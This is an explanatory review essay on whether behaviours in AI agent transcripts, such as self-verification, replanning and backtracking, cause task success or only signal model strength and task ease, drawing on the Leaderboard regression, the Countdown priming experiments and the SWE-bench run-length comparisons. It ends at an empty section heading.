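# Do Agent Behaviours Such as Self-Verification Cause Task Success or Only Signal Capability?

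## What a transcript shows and what it means for a behaviour to cause success

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last one. Agents repair software, search the web, analyse data and operate computers through a command line. A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Many papers use "trajectory" or "log" instead of "transcript".

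Transcripts repeatedly show agents running tests, changing their plans, calling tools and reasoning at length, and agents that do these things often succeed more than those that do not. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents and found that agents which gathered context before editing and validated more succeeded more often. The behaviour may cause the success, or it may only indicate a strong model or an easy task. Its effect may also depend on what information the step provides. Depending on which explanation is right, making an agent check its work more often could improve it or only slow it down.

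### One repair run

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes the transcript of a short run in which an agent repairs an unfinished proof that n + m = m + n. The proof is written in Coq, a language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows, and two of its arguments have been left as placeholders. The agent has to fill them in, compile the file and leave the compiled output on disk. The agent is the model GLM-5.2 in a plain scaffold with a single terminal. At each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and some shell commands.

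The agent notes what is missing and how it plans to prove each case. It then writes a complete proof into the file with a shell command, which is a tool call (an action that reaches outside the model). Next it runs the compiler and lists the directory. This is self-verification, a step in which the agent checks its own work by rereading it or running something. The compiler reports an error on line 13, and the output file does not exist. The agent concludes from the message that it applied one hypothesis in the wrong direction and chooses a different tactic for that case, which is replanning. It rewrites the file, compiles again, sees no error and stops. The benchmark's official grader passed the final state, but the first complete version failed when Luo and colleagues restored and graded it.

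The passages of analysis between the commands are the agent's reasoning, and here each is a few sentences long. Long reasoning is the same kind of text but runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some of it may be reflection, which is reasoning that continues after the model has reached a candidate answer. *ReflCtrl* (2025), a study of how to control reflection, gives an example from a school arithmetic problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. After working out that she earns 18 dollars a day, the model writes that it should double-check, repeats the subtraction, and then redoes the whole calculation with letters for the quantities, all without changing its answer.

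Even in this short run, the behaviours are hard to categorise. Compiling tested the proof, but the task required the compiled file anyway, and changing one tactic is a small change to count as a new plan. To classify such behaviours, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines ten actions based on descriptions in research papers. Planning decides what to do next, reasoning works on information the model already has, evaluating judges quality or correctness, and reflecting looks back over the agent's own process, whether or not a candidate answer exists yet. Luo and colleagues define self-verification more narrowly than most. They count a check only if a complete solution exists and the agent obtains outside evidence about it, so announcing that the work is done does not qualify.

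### How researchers label behaviours

Most studies have too much text to read it all by hand. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel, from one set of hacking exercises. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) sorted the actions from 120 software-repair runs partly by hand into eight categories, such as "search", "reproduce" and "run tests". The categories did not fit 8.3% of the actions. Larger studies rely on fixed text rules or on a language model with a rubric.

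A text rule labels an action by matching patterns in the command and the response to it. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's scheme, an edit followed by a syntax error gets one symbol, a test run without errors gets another, and a script whose name begins with "reproduce" counts as validation. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, applied such rules to 143,209 runs. Rules take little compute and give the same label every time, but they depend only on surface features of the text. On a sample of 500 actions, Badertdinov and Golubev's rules matched the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time for the main type of action and 68.8% for the type of edit. The rules do not use the agent's reasoning. A rule that looks for test frameworks would probably miss the check in the Coq run, because the agent tested its proof by compiling it.

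The usual rule for labelling reasoning text is a list of keywords, such as "wait". *ReflCtrl* compares its keyword rule with a language model's labels on 28,413 reasoning steps and reports 87.3% agreement. A rule that never flagged anything would have reached 82.7%, because the language model found reflection in only 17.3% of the steps. About a third of the steps that the keywords flagged were not reflection according to the language model, and the keywords missed 41% of the steps that it labelled as reflection.

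A language model given a rubric, a written decision procedure for one behaviour, can judge meaning as well as wording. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise starting with a general question, reading examples, narrowing the question into necessary and sufficient conditions, and then testing the labels against human ones on transcripts not used to write the rubric. Luo and colleagues had three models label every run and took the majority view. On 20 runs with human-corrected labels, the three models were right 77% to 87% of the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a judge model removed false positives from keyword detection and caught reflection that keywords would miss, but mislabelled long and complicated answers.

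Agreement also falls as the labels get finer. Gao and colleagues' human annotators agreed on 86% of quotations when choosing among the ten broad actions, 48% among 46 narrower ones and 30% among the 120 narrowest. At the narrowest level, language models agreed with one another far more than the humans did, though on a different set of transcripts. The models may agree only because they interpret transcripts in similar ways, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that a label is right.

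### What labelling errors do to a correlation

Random labelling errors shrink the gap in success rates between runs with and without a check. Suppose 100 runs contain a check and 70 of them succeed, while another 100 contain none and 40 succeed. The gap is 30 points. If the labeller mislabels one run in five in each group, regardless of outcome, the runs labelled "checked" succeed 64% of the time and the others 46%, so the gap falls to 18 points. Statisticians call this attenuation, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of it for language-model labels in general.

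Labelling errors that depend on the outcome are worse, because they can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose half of 200 runs succeed, and half of the successes and half of the failures include a check. A judge who can see the outcome wrongly labels 10 successful runs as "checked" and 10 failed runs as "unchecked". The labels are still 90% accurate, but runs labelled "checked" succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%.

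In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) describe the bias in general as the average, over all cases, of the label's error multiplied by the effect of changing that label on the estimate. High accuracy makes the error zero in most cases, but the average can still be large if the remaining errors are mostly in the same direction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds that such errors can exaggerate a relationship or even reverse it. Luo and colleagues hid the official result from their judges, which removes the most direct way for the outcome to affect the labels. A rubric's wording can still make the labels depend on the outcome. For example, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) count verification on one coding benchmark only if the agent's self-made test passes, so a run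 whose test fails counts as unverified even though the agent did check.

### Two versions of the same run

Even perfect labels of the behaviours in a transcript would not show whether those behaviours caused success. The causal effect of a behaviour is the difference in outcome between two versions of one run that are identical until the agent performs the behaviour in one version and not in the other. If Y(1) is the outcome with the behaviour and Y(0) is the outcome without it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one version happens, so a transcript shows only one of the two outcomes. Model outputs are also partly random, so the same starting point can lead to success in one attempt and failure in the next. The effect is then a difference between two probabilities of success. For example, if an agent restarted many times from just before a check succeeds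 in 60% of attempts with the check and 45% without it, the check raises the probability of success from that point in the run by 15 percentage points.

An estimate of a behaviour's effect needs to specify what the run without that behaviour looks like. If we delete the compile commands from the Coq run, the compiled file never appears, so the run fails however good the proof is. If we instead let the agent compile but hide the error message, the comparison isolates the effect of what the agent learned from the check. These are different effects, and "the effect of verification" in a paper may refer to either.

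A collection of transcripts supplies a different quantity: the success rate of runs that contain the behaviour (B = 1) minus the success rate of runs that do not (B = 0). With E for an average, that gap splits into two parts:

E[Y | B=1] − E[Y | B=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | B=1] + (E[Y(0) | B=1] − E[Y(0) | B=0])

The first term after the equals sign is the behaviour's effect in the runs that contain it. The bracketed term is how much better those runs would have done than the others even without the behaviour. The raw gap equals the effect only when the bracketed term is zero, and the transcripts don't guarantee that it is. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against making causal claims without an experiment or a design that imitates one, even after adjusting statistically for model and task.

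### Three causal questions

"Does verification help?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one need not carry over to the others.

In the Coq run, the compiler's message very plausibly changed the outcome, since the first proof failed the official grader and the repaired one passed. Replay, which restarts a run from a saved point with a different action, can directly test whether a particular step changed that run's outcome.

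Whether a prompt or tool that induces a behaviour would raise the success rate depends on what agents already do. Luo and colleagues studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks and found that, once a complete solution existed, the agents checked it in 99.5% of runs, although nothing in the scaffold's basic prompt told them to. Because almost every run already includes a check, an instruction to check could only change how these agents check, even though checks may be decisive in single runs. Prompt experiments are also hard to interpret because one setting tends to change several behaviours together. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared the lowest and highest reasoning effort for one model in one scaffold, the average number of actions rose from 31 to 54, and the share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. A change in success between those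 settings could not be attributed to any one of these behaviours alone.

Training a behaviour into a model can change the model in other ways too. A model trained on transcripts full of checks also learns from everything else in them, including the code style, the order of the work and the knowledge used to choose what to check. The model may improve for those reasons, or it may learn to run checks without learning to interpret the results. So even if prompting for a behaviour raises the success rate, training it in may not, and vice versa.

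### Where the head start comes from

Model capability is the most obvious source of confounding. For example, a strong model might verify in 90 of 100 runs and a weak one in 20 of 100. If the strong model succeeds 80% of the time and the weak one 30%, whether or not they verify, then verification will correlate with success across the pooled runs without causing it.

| | Verified runs | Successes | Unverified runs | Successes |
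|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Weak model | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Pooled | 110 | 78 (71%) | 90 | 32 (36%) |

When runs from both models are pooled, verified runs succeed about twice as often as unverified ones, even though verification has no effect here. The whole 35-point gap arises because most of the verified runs come from the strong model and most of the unverified runs from the weak one. Within each model the gap is zero. Capability is a confounder here, something that affects both the behaviour and the outcome. Ten times as many runs would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the same two percentages more precise.

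Task difficulty can have the opposite effect, making a useful check look harmful if agents check more when a task is hard. *ReflCtrl* found that one model reflected in 25.8% of its reasoning steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and verifies in 20 of the easy runs and 80 of the hard ones. Verifying raises its success rate from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 30% to 40% on hard ones. Overall, verified runs succeed 50 times in 100 and unverified runs 70 times in 100, so verifying appears to lower the success rate by 20 points even though it adds 10 points on both easy and hard tasks.

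Mehtiyev and Assunção name both confounders and show why removing one is not enough. Comparing an agent's successes with its own failures holds the agent fixed but lets task difficulty vary, while comparing different agents on one task holds difficulty fixed but lets the agent vary. They give the example of two runs on the same one-line bug in Django, a web framework, using the same scaffold. Claude 4 Sonnet made one edit, checked it several times and solved the task in 37 actions. GPT-4, a much older model, found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors in 36 actions, never ran the project's tests and failed. GPT-4 would most likely have failed even if it had run the tests, because it could not write a valid edit.

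The scaffold, like the model, can confound the link between a behaviour and success. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, points out that short runs could be linked to success because the scaffold forces early stopping, searches efficiently or has a small step budget.

The remaining source is reverse influence, in which the course of the run determines the behaviour. An agent can test a finished solution only if it produces one. Of Luo and colleagues' 2,669 runs, 107 never produced a complete solution, and only about a dozen of the others went without a check. Splitting these runs into "verified" and "unverified" would therefore give an unverified group of roughly 120 runs, nine-tenths of which had nothing to verify and had failed for other reasons. Luo and colleagues avoid this by starting their measurements at the first complete solution.

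Counting an agent's checks, instead of recording whether it checked at all, biases the comparison against checking, because a run that goes badly has more time and more reasons to check. The Coq agent compiled twice because its first proof was wrong; with a correct proof it would have compiled once. A similar effect may explain a pattern that Gao and colleagues found in 32 software-repair runs, half of them successful. Over whole runs, "reflecting" made up about the same share of the labels in successes and failures, between 9% and 10%. In the last three turns it made up 9.5% in the failures and 2.8% in the successes. The sample is small, and the interval around the difference runs from about 1 to 12 percentage points, but the timing is consistent with agents reflecting because the run is already going badly.

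## The view that the behaviours produce success

The first argument for a causal effect is that agents' tasks are long. Repairing software or answering a question from several websites can take dozens of actions, many of which depend on earlier ones. An agent can get some of these actions wrong and still finish the task if it notices and repairs its mistakes, but otherwise it has to get them all right.

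### Why repair matters more on long tasks

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution as a path from a starting state to a goal, with some probability of error at each step. If one uncorrected error ruins the result, the chance of success falls quickly as the path gets longer. For example, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, completes 10 steps without an error 82% of the time, 50 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps 13% of the time.

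If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its success rate then rises to 90% over 10 steps, 61% over 50 and 37% over 100. Repair raises the success rate by about a tenth on the 10-step task and nearly triples it on the 100-step task.

Repair requires the agent to recognise that its current approach cannot succeed, return to an earlier point and try something else. Cai and colleagues call the return backtracking and treat checking as the signal that prompts it. A check that finds an error can help the outcome only if the agent acts on it. In the Coq run, the compiler's message was the signal, and changing the tactic was the repair.

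The argument is sensitive to false alarms. If the agent in the example also misjudges 1% of its correct steps and breaks them while trying to repair them, its success rate over 50 steps drops from 61% to 37%, about the same as with no checking. Correct steps far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit. The arithmetic shows that repair can matter a great deal on long tasks, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how accurate the checks are.

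Real agents often make errors, even in runs that succeed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports at least one tool-use failure in every successful run on one coding benchmark and in 84% of successful runs on a research reproduction benchmark, so success on those tasks usually meant getting past an error.

### The Leaderboard's transcript analysis

The Leaderboard is a project led from Princeton University that runs many models and scaffolds under common conditions. Its researchers carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, then used a language model to look for particular behaviours in some of the transcripts. Their analysis of verification and self-correction covers 1,634 transcripts from 36 pairs of model and scaffold, made up of 12 model configurations on three benchmarks, each with a scaffold built for it. In AssistantBench the agent answers questions that require several steps of web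 browsing, in SciCode it writes code that implements scientific algorithms, and in CORE-Bench Hard it reproduces a paper's results from the paper's code. The researchers dropped a fourth benchmark, TAU-bench, after they found from the transcripts that its scaffold contained examples from the test set.

The judge was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, run through a tool called Docent. Its six rubrics covered violated instructions, tool-use failures, obstacles in the environment, shortcuts, verification, and self-correction, meaning successful recovery from an error. The rubrics for verification and self-correction differ so much between benchmarks that each label refers to quite different actions.

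| Benchmark | What counts as verification | What counts as self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Checking key results against an independent second source before answering | A failed navigation step that succeeds on the second or third try |
| SciCode | Writing at least one test of the code and passing it | Fixing a failed self-made test, or recovering from a failed tool call |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Producing the required output files before writing the final report | Finding a needed file after a first search failed |

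On all three benchmarks, runs with either label succeeded more often than runs without it.

| Benchmark | Behaviour | Success with it | Success without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Verification | 76.7% | 55.3% | 1.39 |
| AssistantBench | Self-correction | 75.6% | 51.6% | 1.47 |
| SciCode | Verification | 50.2% | 26.9% | 1.87 |
| SciCode | Self-correction | 48.3% | 31.4% | 1.54 |
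| CORE-Bench Hard | Verification | 30.0% | 26.5% | 1.13 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Self-correction | 28.8% | 9.7% | 2.97 |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses these figures to report that verifying agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These percentages are relative. The 13% on CORE-Bench is a gap of 3.5 percentage points, and the 87% on SciCode is a gap of 23 points. The paper also reports that agents that fixed an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed, but the highest ratio in its detailed results is 2.97.

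The largest verification gap is on SciCode, the benchmark where the label is least informative. Verification there means passing a self-made test, and a run counts as successful if the agent solves at least one part of the task, because agents solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in full. An agent whose code works is more likely both to pass its own test and to solve part of the task, even if running the test changed nothing.

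AssistantBench's rubric is much closer to the ordinary meaning of checking, and its 21-point gap is harder to dismiss, though two features of the comparison may still inflate it. The researchers left out runs in which the agent declined to answer. The benchmark tells agents not to guess, so an agent that finds a contradiction in its second source may decline, and its run is then excluded from the verified group. The scaffold also stops agents after 20 steps, so an agent that finds a good answer early has steps left for a second source, while one that struggles may have none.

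The self-correction label has a different weakness. It applies only to repairs that worked, so the comparison group includes agents that stayed stuck, which almost by definition hurts a run, as well as agents that never made the error. The threefold gap on CORE-Bench also rests on few runs without the label. If both CORE-Bench comparisons cover the same runs, the overall success rate must lie between 26.5% and 28.8%, which is possible only if about 88% or more of the runs carry the self-correction label. The 9.7% success rate for runs without it then describes at most about one run in eight.

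The researchers checked only some of the labels against human judgement. They read 31 CORE-Bench runs that the judge had labelled as verified and agreed with every label. They report no such check for verification on the other two benchmarks, or for self-correction on any of the three. They measured only false positives, because finding missed cases would have meant reading many long transcripts in full.

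### "Correlated with" or "increase"

The researchers write in their chart's caption that verification "is correlated with higher task success rate", but in the text they write that agents that verify candidate solutions with tools "increase their likelihood of success". The difference matters because the rates in the table come from a plain comparison of runs with and without the label. That comparison pools 12 model configurations and all the tasks in each benchmark, so strong models or easy tasks could produce the same gaps.

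The 2025 preprint of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* does not adjust for either. The 2026 conference version adds a logistic regression, which predicts whether a run succeeds from several features at once. The regression includes a separate term for each benchmark, model and task, along with the number of messages in the run and five of the behaviour labels. With the other features held constant, verification multiplies the odds of success by 1.87 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.53) and self-correction multiplies them by 1.58 (1.21 to 2.07).

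Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 1.87 does not mean that success is 1.87 times as likely. It implies a rise from 30% to 44% in a run's chance of success, or from 50% to 65%. In the slides *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Kirgis (2025), one of the Leaderboard's researchers, reports that agents are "nearly twice as likely to succeed" when they can verify. If Kirgis is describing the regression, that phrase overstates the result for all but the hardest tasks.

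The regression is still the best evidence for the causal view in the Leaderboard's data. It includes terms for model and task, which should have absorbed the association if verification only marked models that are better on average or tasks that are easier on average. Run length does not explain the association either. Ten extra messages are associated with only 4% higher odds of success, and Kirgis puts the gain from five more steps at 3%. In the same project, higher reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. How agents used their steps seems to have mattered more than the number of steps.

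Even after this adjustment, a particular task may be easier for one model for reasons that neither the model's average strength nor the task's average difficulty captures. The Leaderboard has a single run for most combinations of agent and task, so the data cannot separate this effect from the effect of checking. The regression also uses the same labels, so if passing a test partly measures whether the code works, adding a term for the model does not fix that.

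An appendix to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* titles these results "Causal inference results", but another appendix describes a much stricter standard. To establish that a failure caused the outcome, the researchers write, they would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error and replay the run from there. They did not, because this was "beyond our computational budget". The same design would work for testing whether checks cause success. Until someone applies it to these tasks, the data show only a correlation, which is consistent with a sizeable benefit from verification but does not measure that benefit.

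### Giving a model the behaviour before it learns

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) intervened directly on the behaviours to learn why reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts, improves some models far more than others. They tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models worked only in text, without tools.

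The researchers compared two models with about three billion parameters each, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. Both received the same training for 250 steps, with four attempts per puzzle, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and its accuracy began to climb.

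A language model counted four behaviours in the models' reasoning:

- verification, which compares a result with what the puzzle requires;
- backtracking, which abandons an approach that is failing;
- subgoal setting, which breaks the problem into intermediate steps;
- backward chaining, which works from the target back towards the given numbers.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before RL began, and its gains during training coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. This alone is only a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways, including their training text.

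Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the models' behaviour before RL. They asked a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to solve 1,200 puzzles using only a prescribed set of behaviours. They then fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 of those solutions, a step they call priming, and ran RL as before. Five sets of examples contained backtracking, either alone, with one other behaviour or with all three others. Llama improved substantially under RL when primed on these sets, and matched or exceeded Qwen.

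Two comparison arms rule out the explanation that priming helps only by making a model write more. One primed models on examples with empty reasoning, and the other on meaningless placeholder text as long as the real examples. After RL, Llama primed on either set reached only about 30% to 35%, roughly its score without priming. Qwen got worse after priming on empty reasoning and stopped using the behaviours it had shown before. This result is close to a removal experiment, although the priming removed all of Qwen's written reasoning, not just the four behaviours.

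Another possibility is that Llama learned how to solve the puzzles from Claude's answers. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama on examples that showed all four behaviours but ended in wrong solutions. After RL, it did as well as when the examples had correct solutions. They concluded that the behaviours mattered more than the correctness of the examples.

They also tried training data more general than Countdown puzzles. They selected one group of mathematical web documents that showed the behaviours and another that showed few of them, and had a model rewrite both in the same question-and-answer format. They then continued pretraining one version of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from the first group and another version on the same amount from the second. After RL on Countdown, the version trained on behaviour-rich text did about as well as Qwen, while the other improved little.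 The text with few of the behaviours is a better control than placeholder text because it is still meaningful mathematics.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude from these results that the presence of the behaviours is "a *causal* factor enabling self-improvement through RL". The experiments support this claim well for Countdown and models of this size, and they support it best for backtracking. Every successful priming set made from puzzles included backtracking, and none included verification without backtracking, so the study does not show that verification alone would have been enough.

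### Learning from a behaviour and benefiting from it in a run

The Countdown experiments avoid the main weakness of the Leaderboard's comparison. Every arm starts with the same Llama model and uses the same kind of puzzle, so neither a stronger starting model nor easier tasks can explain the gap between arms. But the outcome is the score after hundreds of steps of further training. The experiments therefore measure whether having a behaviour lets a model benefit from RL, not whether a single check makes an otherwise failing run succeed.

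Gandhi and colleagues propose that RL can strengthen only what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. If Llama never backtracks, training has no backtracking to reinforce. Priming makes the model backtrack often enough for RL to reinforce the behaviour. A model could gain a lot this way even if each backtrack helped only slightly at first.

Changes in the behaviours during RL give some indirect evidence about whether they help within a single run. When Llama started with all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. A model chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, and this kind of training makes a choice more likely when the attempt then earns more reward than expected from that point. This resembles comparing two continuations of one run, so the rise in verification suggests that verifying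 helped. But training can also strengthen habits that merely accompany useful steps, so the rise does not measure the effect of verifying. The two weakened behaviours persisted when either one was paired with backtracking alone, so a behaviour's survival depended on what else the model was doing.

Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later, it tried one combination after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. It was still testing candidates, but a labeller counting written checks in the transcripts would have found fewer of them.

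The puzzle also favours the error-repair argument because comparing a number with a target is quick and nearly always reliable, so false alarms should be rare. Agents that repair software or search the web seldom have such a clear test. Priming also gave Llama a habit of checking that current agents rarely lack. The ten agents that Luo and colleagues studied checked almost every complete solution without special instructions. The Countdown result therefore helps explain how models acquire such habits, but it gives little guidance on whether an agent that already checks its work should do so more often.

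### How later experiments narrowed the claim

Cai and colleagues repeated the basic design with finer control over backtracking. They used a search program to write worked solutions to Countdown and Sudoku puzzles, with an exact number of wrong turns and recoveries in each. They built similar examples from hand-written rules for a third task, Arc 1D, in which the solver infers a rule that transforms a row of cells. They then fine-tuned three small models on the examples and applied RL. The final accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

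| Backtracks in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

The Countdown column confirms the earlier finding with a stricter control, since the examples without backtracks contain correct, meaningful reasoning. All three models scored 21 to 31 points higher with one backtrack than with none. In a later test, a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 47.6% with one backtrack and 35.2% with none. But both Qwen2.5 models did worse with three backtracks than with none, and on Arc 1D all three models did best with none.

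Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks call for more backtracking, but they tested only three tasks, which is few for a general rule. The untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores also barely differed between them. It solved 1.8% of Arc 1D problems, 0.4% of Countdown puzzles and no Sudokus. Training was also unstable. On Sudoku, the same model reached 28.9% after training on examples with five backtracks, but 0% after training on examples with either one or ten. It is safer to conclude that the benefit depends on the task and that training can include too much of a behaviour.

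Cai and colleagues ran two other experiments that bear on the finding that wrong solutions work as well as right ones. In the first, wrong examples often helped later RL, but these were short solutions that the models had written themselves, mostly without backtracking. They suspect that the format of the reasoning alone prepares a model for RL, so some of the benefit in the wrong-solution arm of the Countdown study may also have come from format. In the second, they kept the backtracking examples intact but attached each one to a different puzzle. RL then achieved almost nothing, which suggests that text that looks like backtracking is not enough if it is unrelated to the problem.

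The case for repair is also limited because starting again can work about as well, provided something outside the agent can pick out the correct attempt. In the arithmetic above, an agent that repairs half its errors succeeds on 61% of 50-step tasks. An agent that repairs nothing but makes two independent attempts gets at least one right 60% of the time.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, tested this trade-off with small models they trained from scratch. Some models learned from full search records, including dead ends, and searched within a single long answer. Others learned only from the correct paths and made many separate attempts. With equal computation, separate attempts did better on Countdown and backtracking did better on Sudoku. Backtracking did worse on Countdown partly because the model copied the search program's inefficient order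 of exploration, while the model trained on correct paths found solutions with far fewer mistakes.

Both sides of this comparison involved checking, though. Qin and colleagues counted the separate attempts as a success if any one of them was correct, which amounts to giving the model that made them a perfect external grader. To choose among its own attempts, an agent without such a grader would need some way of checking them.

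When Qin and colleagues added RL, the models trained to backtrack improved at every level of computation, while the models trained only on correct paths became better at a single attempt but gained less from repeated attempts. These findings agree with the Countdown priming results in a different setting, and researchers have since applied priming to agents that search the web. The causal claim these experiments best support is that, on some search problems, a model that can already abandon a failing line of work learns more from reward during training than one that cannot.

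## The view that the behaviours mark strong models and easy tasks

The Countdown experiments gave small models a useful habit they had lacked. Among coding agents in use, those that check most also tend to run on the strongest models, which might succeed just as often without the checks. On this view, a check in a transcript is mostly a sign that the model is strong or the task is easy.

The best evidence for this view comes from Mehtiyev and Assunção, whose 9,374 runs are public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its change to the code passes tests that the agent cannot see. The 19 agents combine 14 models with eight scaffolds, and nearly every agent attempted every task. Of the 500 tasks, 55 were solved by no agent, 29 by every agent, and 416 by some agents but not others.

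### Run length points both ways

Earlier studies had found that failed runs tend to be longer. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three agents on two sets of SWE-bench tasks and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. They suggested stopping long runs early to save computation. In Bouzenia and Pradel's smaller sample, an agent called RepairAgent averaged 40 steps in failed runs and 22 in successful ones, though another agent showed no such difference.

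Mehtiyev and Assunção first tested this pattern by comparing the lengths of each agent's successful and failed runs across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%.

They then compared agents on the same task. For each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, they took the difference between the two groups' average run lengths. The result reversed, with successful agents averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Successful agents took more steps on 263 of the tasks, or 63%. If length were unrelated to success within a task, a pattern this consistent would arise by chance about twice in a billion times.

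Both results can hold because run length depends on both the task and the agent. Every agent in the study took more steps on harder tasks. Each agent fails mostly on hard tasks, so its failed runs are long. On any one task, the successful runs tend to be longer because they come mostly from stronger agents, which tend to take more steps than weaker ones.

An invented example shows that these two facts are enough to produce the reversal. Two agents each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The strong agent always takes 40 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, and it solves 90 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The weak agent always takes 30 steps on an easy task and 50 on a hard one, and it solves 60 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. The average run lengths are as follows.

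| Comparison | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, all tasks | 47 steps | 57 steps |
| Weak agent, all tasks | 33 steps | 44 steps |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 36 steps | 32 steps |
| Hard tasks, both agents | 58 steps | 54 steps |

In the example, failed runs are longer than successful ones when we fix the agent and shorter when we fix the task, although length never affects success.

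The same conditions appear in the earlier data from Majgaonkar and colleagues, where SWE-agent solved 333 of the 500 Verified tasks and OpenHands solved 265. SWE-agent's successful runs averaged 152 steps, while OpenHands's failed runs averaged 99. Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its own successful ones, but on a task that only SWE-agent solved, the successful run would typically be longer. Part of that gap may only reflect how each scaffold divides its work into steps, which is another reason not to conclude from the same-task result that working longer helps.

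Task difficulty explains much more than run length. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. When a task that an agent solved was paired with one that it failed, the solved task was the one that more of the other agents had solved in 92% of pairs. Which tasks an agent solves can therefore mostly be predicted without reading a transcript. Across several benchmarks, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variance in results to task difficulty and another 26% to differences between benchmarks.

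### Habits that go with success

Because run length was ambiguous, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at how agents use their steps. They measured when each agent first edits the code, how much of its first ten steps it spends editing, and what share of all its steps it spends on validation, such as running tests or scripts that reproduce the bug. They then correlated each measure with the agent's overall success rate.

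| Habit | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending a larger share of steps on validation | +0.50 |

Agents differ widely in behaviour and success. An agent running Claude 3 Opus edits immediately and solves 15% of the tasks, while one running the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 first edits at step 9.4 on average and solves most of them. The share of steps spent on validation ranges from 0.1% to 39.3% across agents.

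However, each correlation is based on only 19 points, one per agent. A correlation of 0.50 from so few points could reflect a true value anywhere from just above zero to nearly 0.8. Several agents also share a model or a scaffold, so the study has fewer than 19 independent cases.

The larger problem is that capability is a confounder here too. Claude Opus 4.5 probably has more knowledge of the libraries involved than Claude 3 Opus, makes fewer coding mistakes and keeps track of longer transcripts. Any trait that improved from one generation to the next would correlate with success across these agents, whether or not it helped.

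The usual remedy is to compare agents of equal capability, but the only measure of capability in this dataset is the success rate. Agents with the same success rate would have no difference in success for a habit to explain. One alternative is to compare runs by the same model. *Four Takeaways from 413K Agent Traces* lists viewing a file before editing it among the intuitive practices whose link with success is confounded.

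### Habits that come with the model

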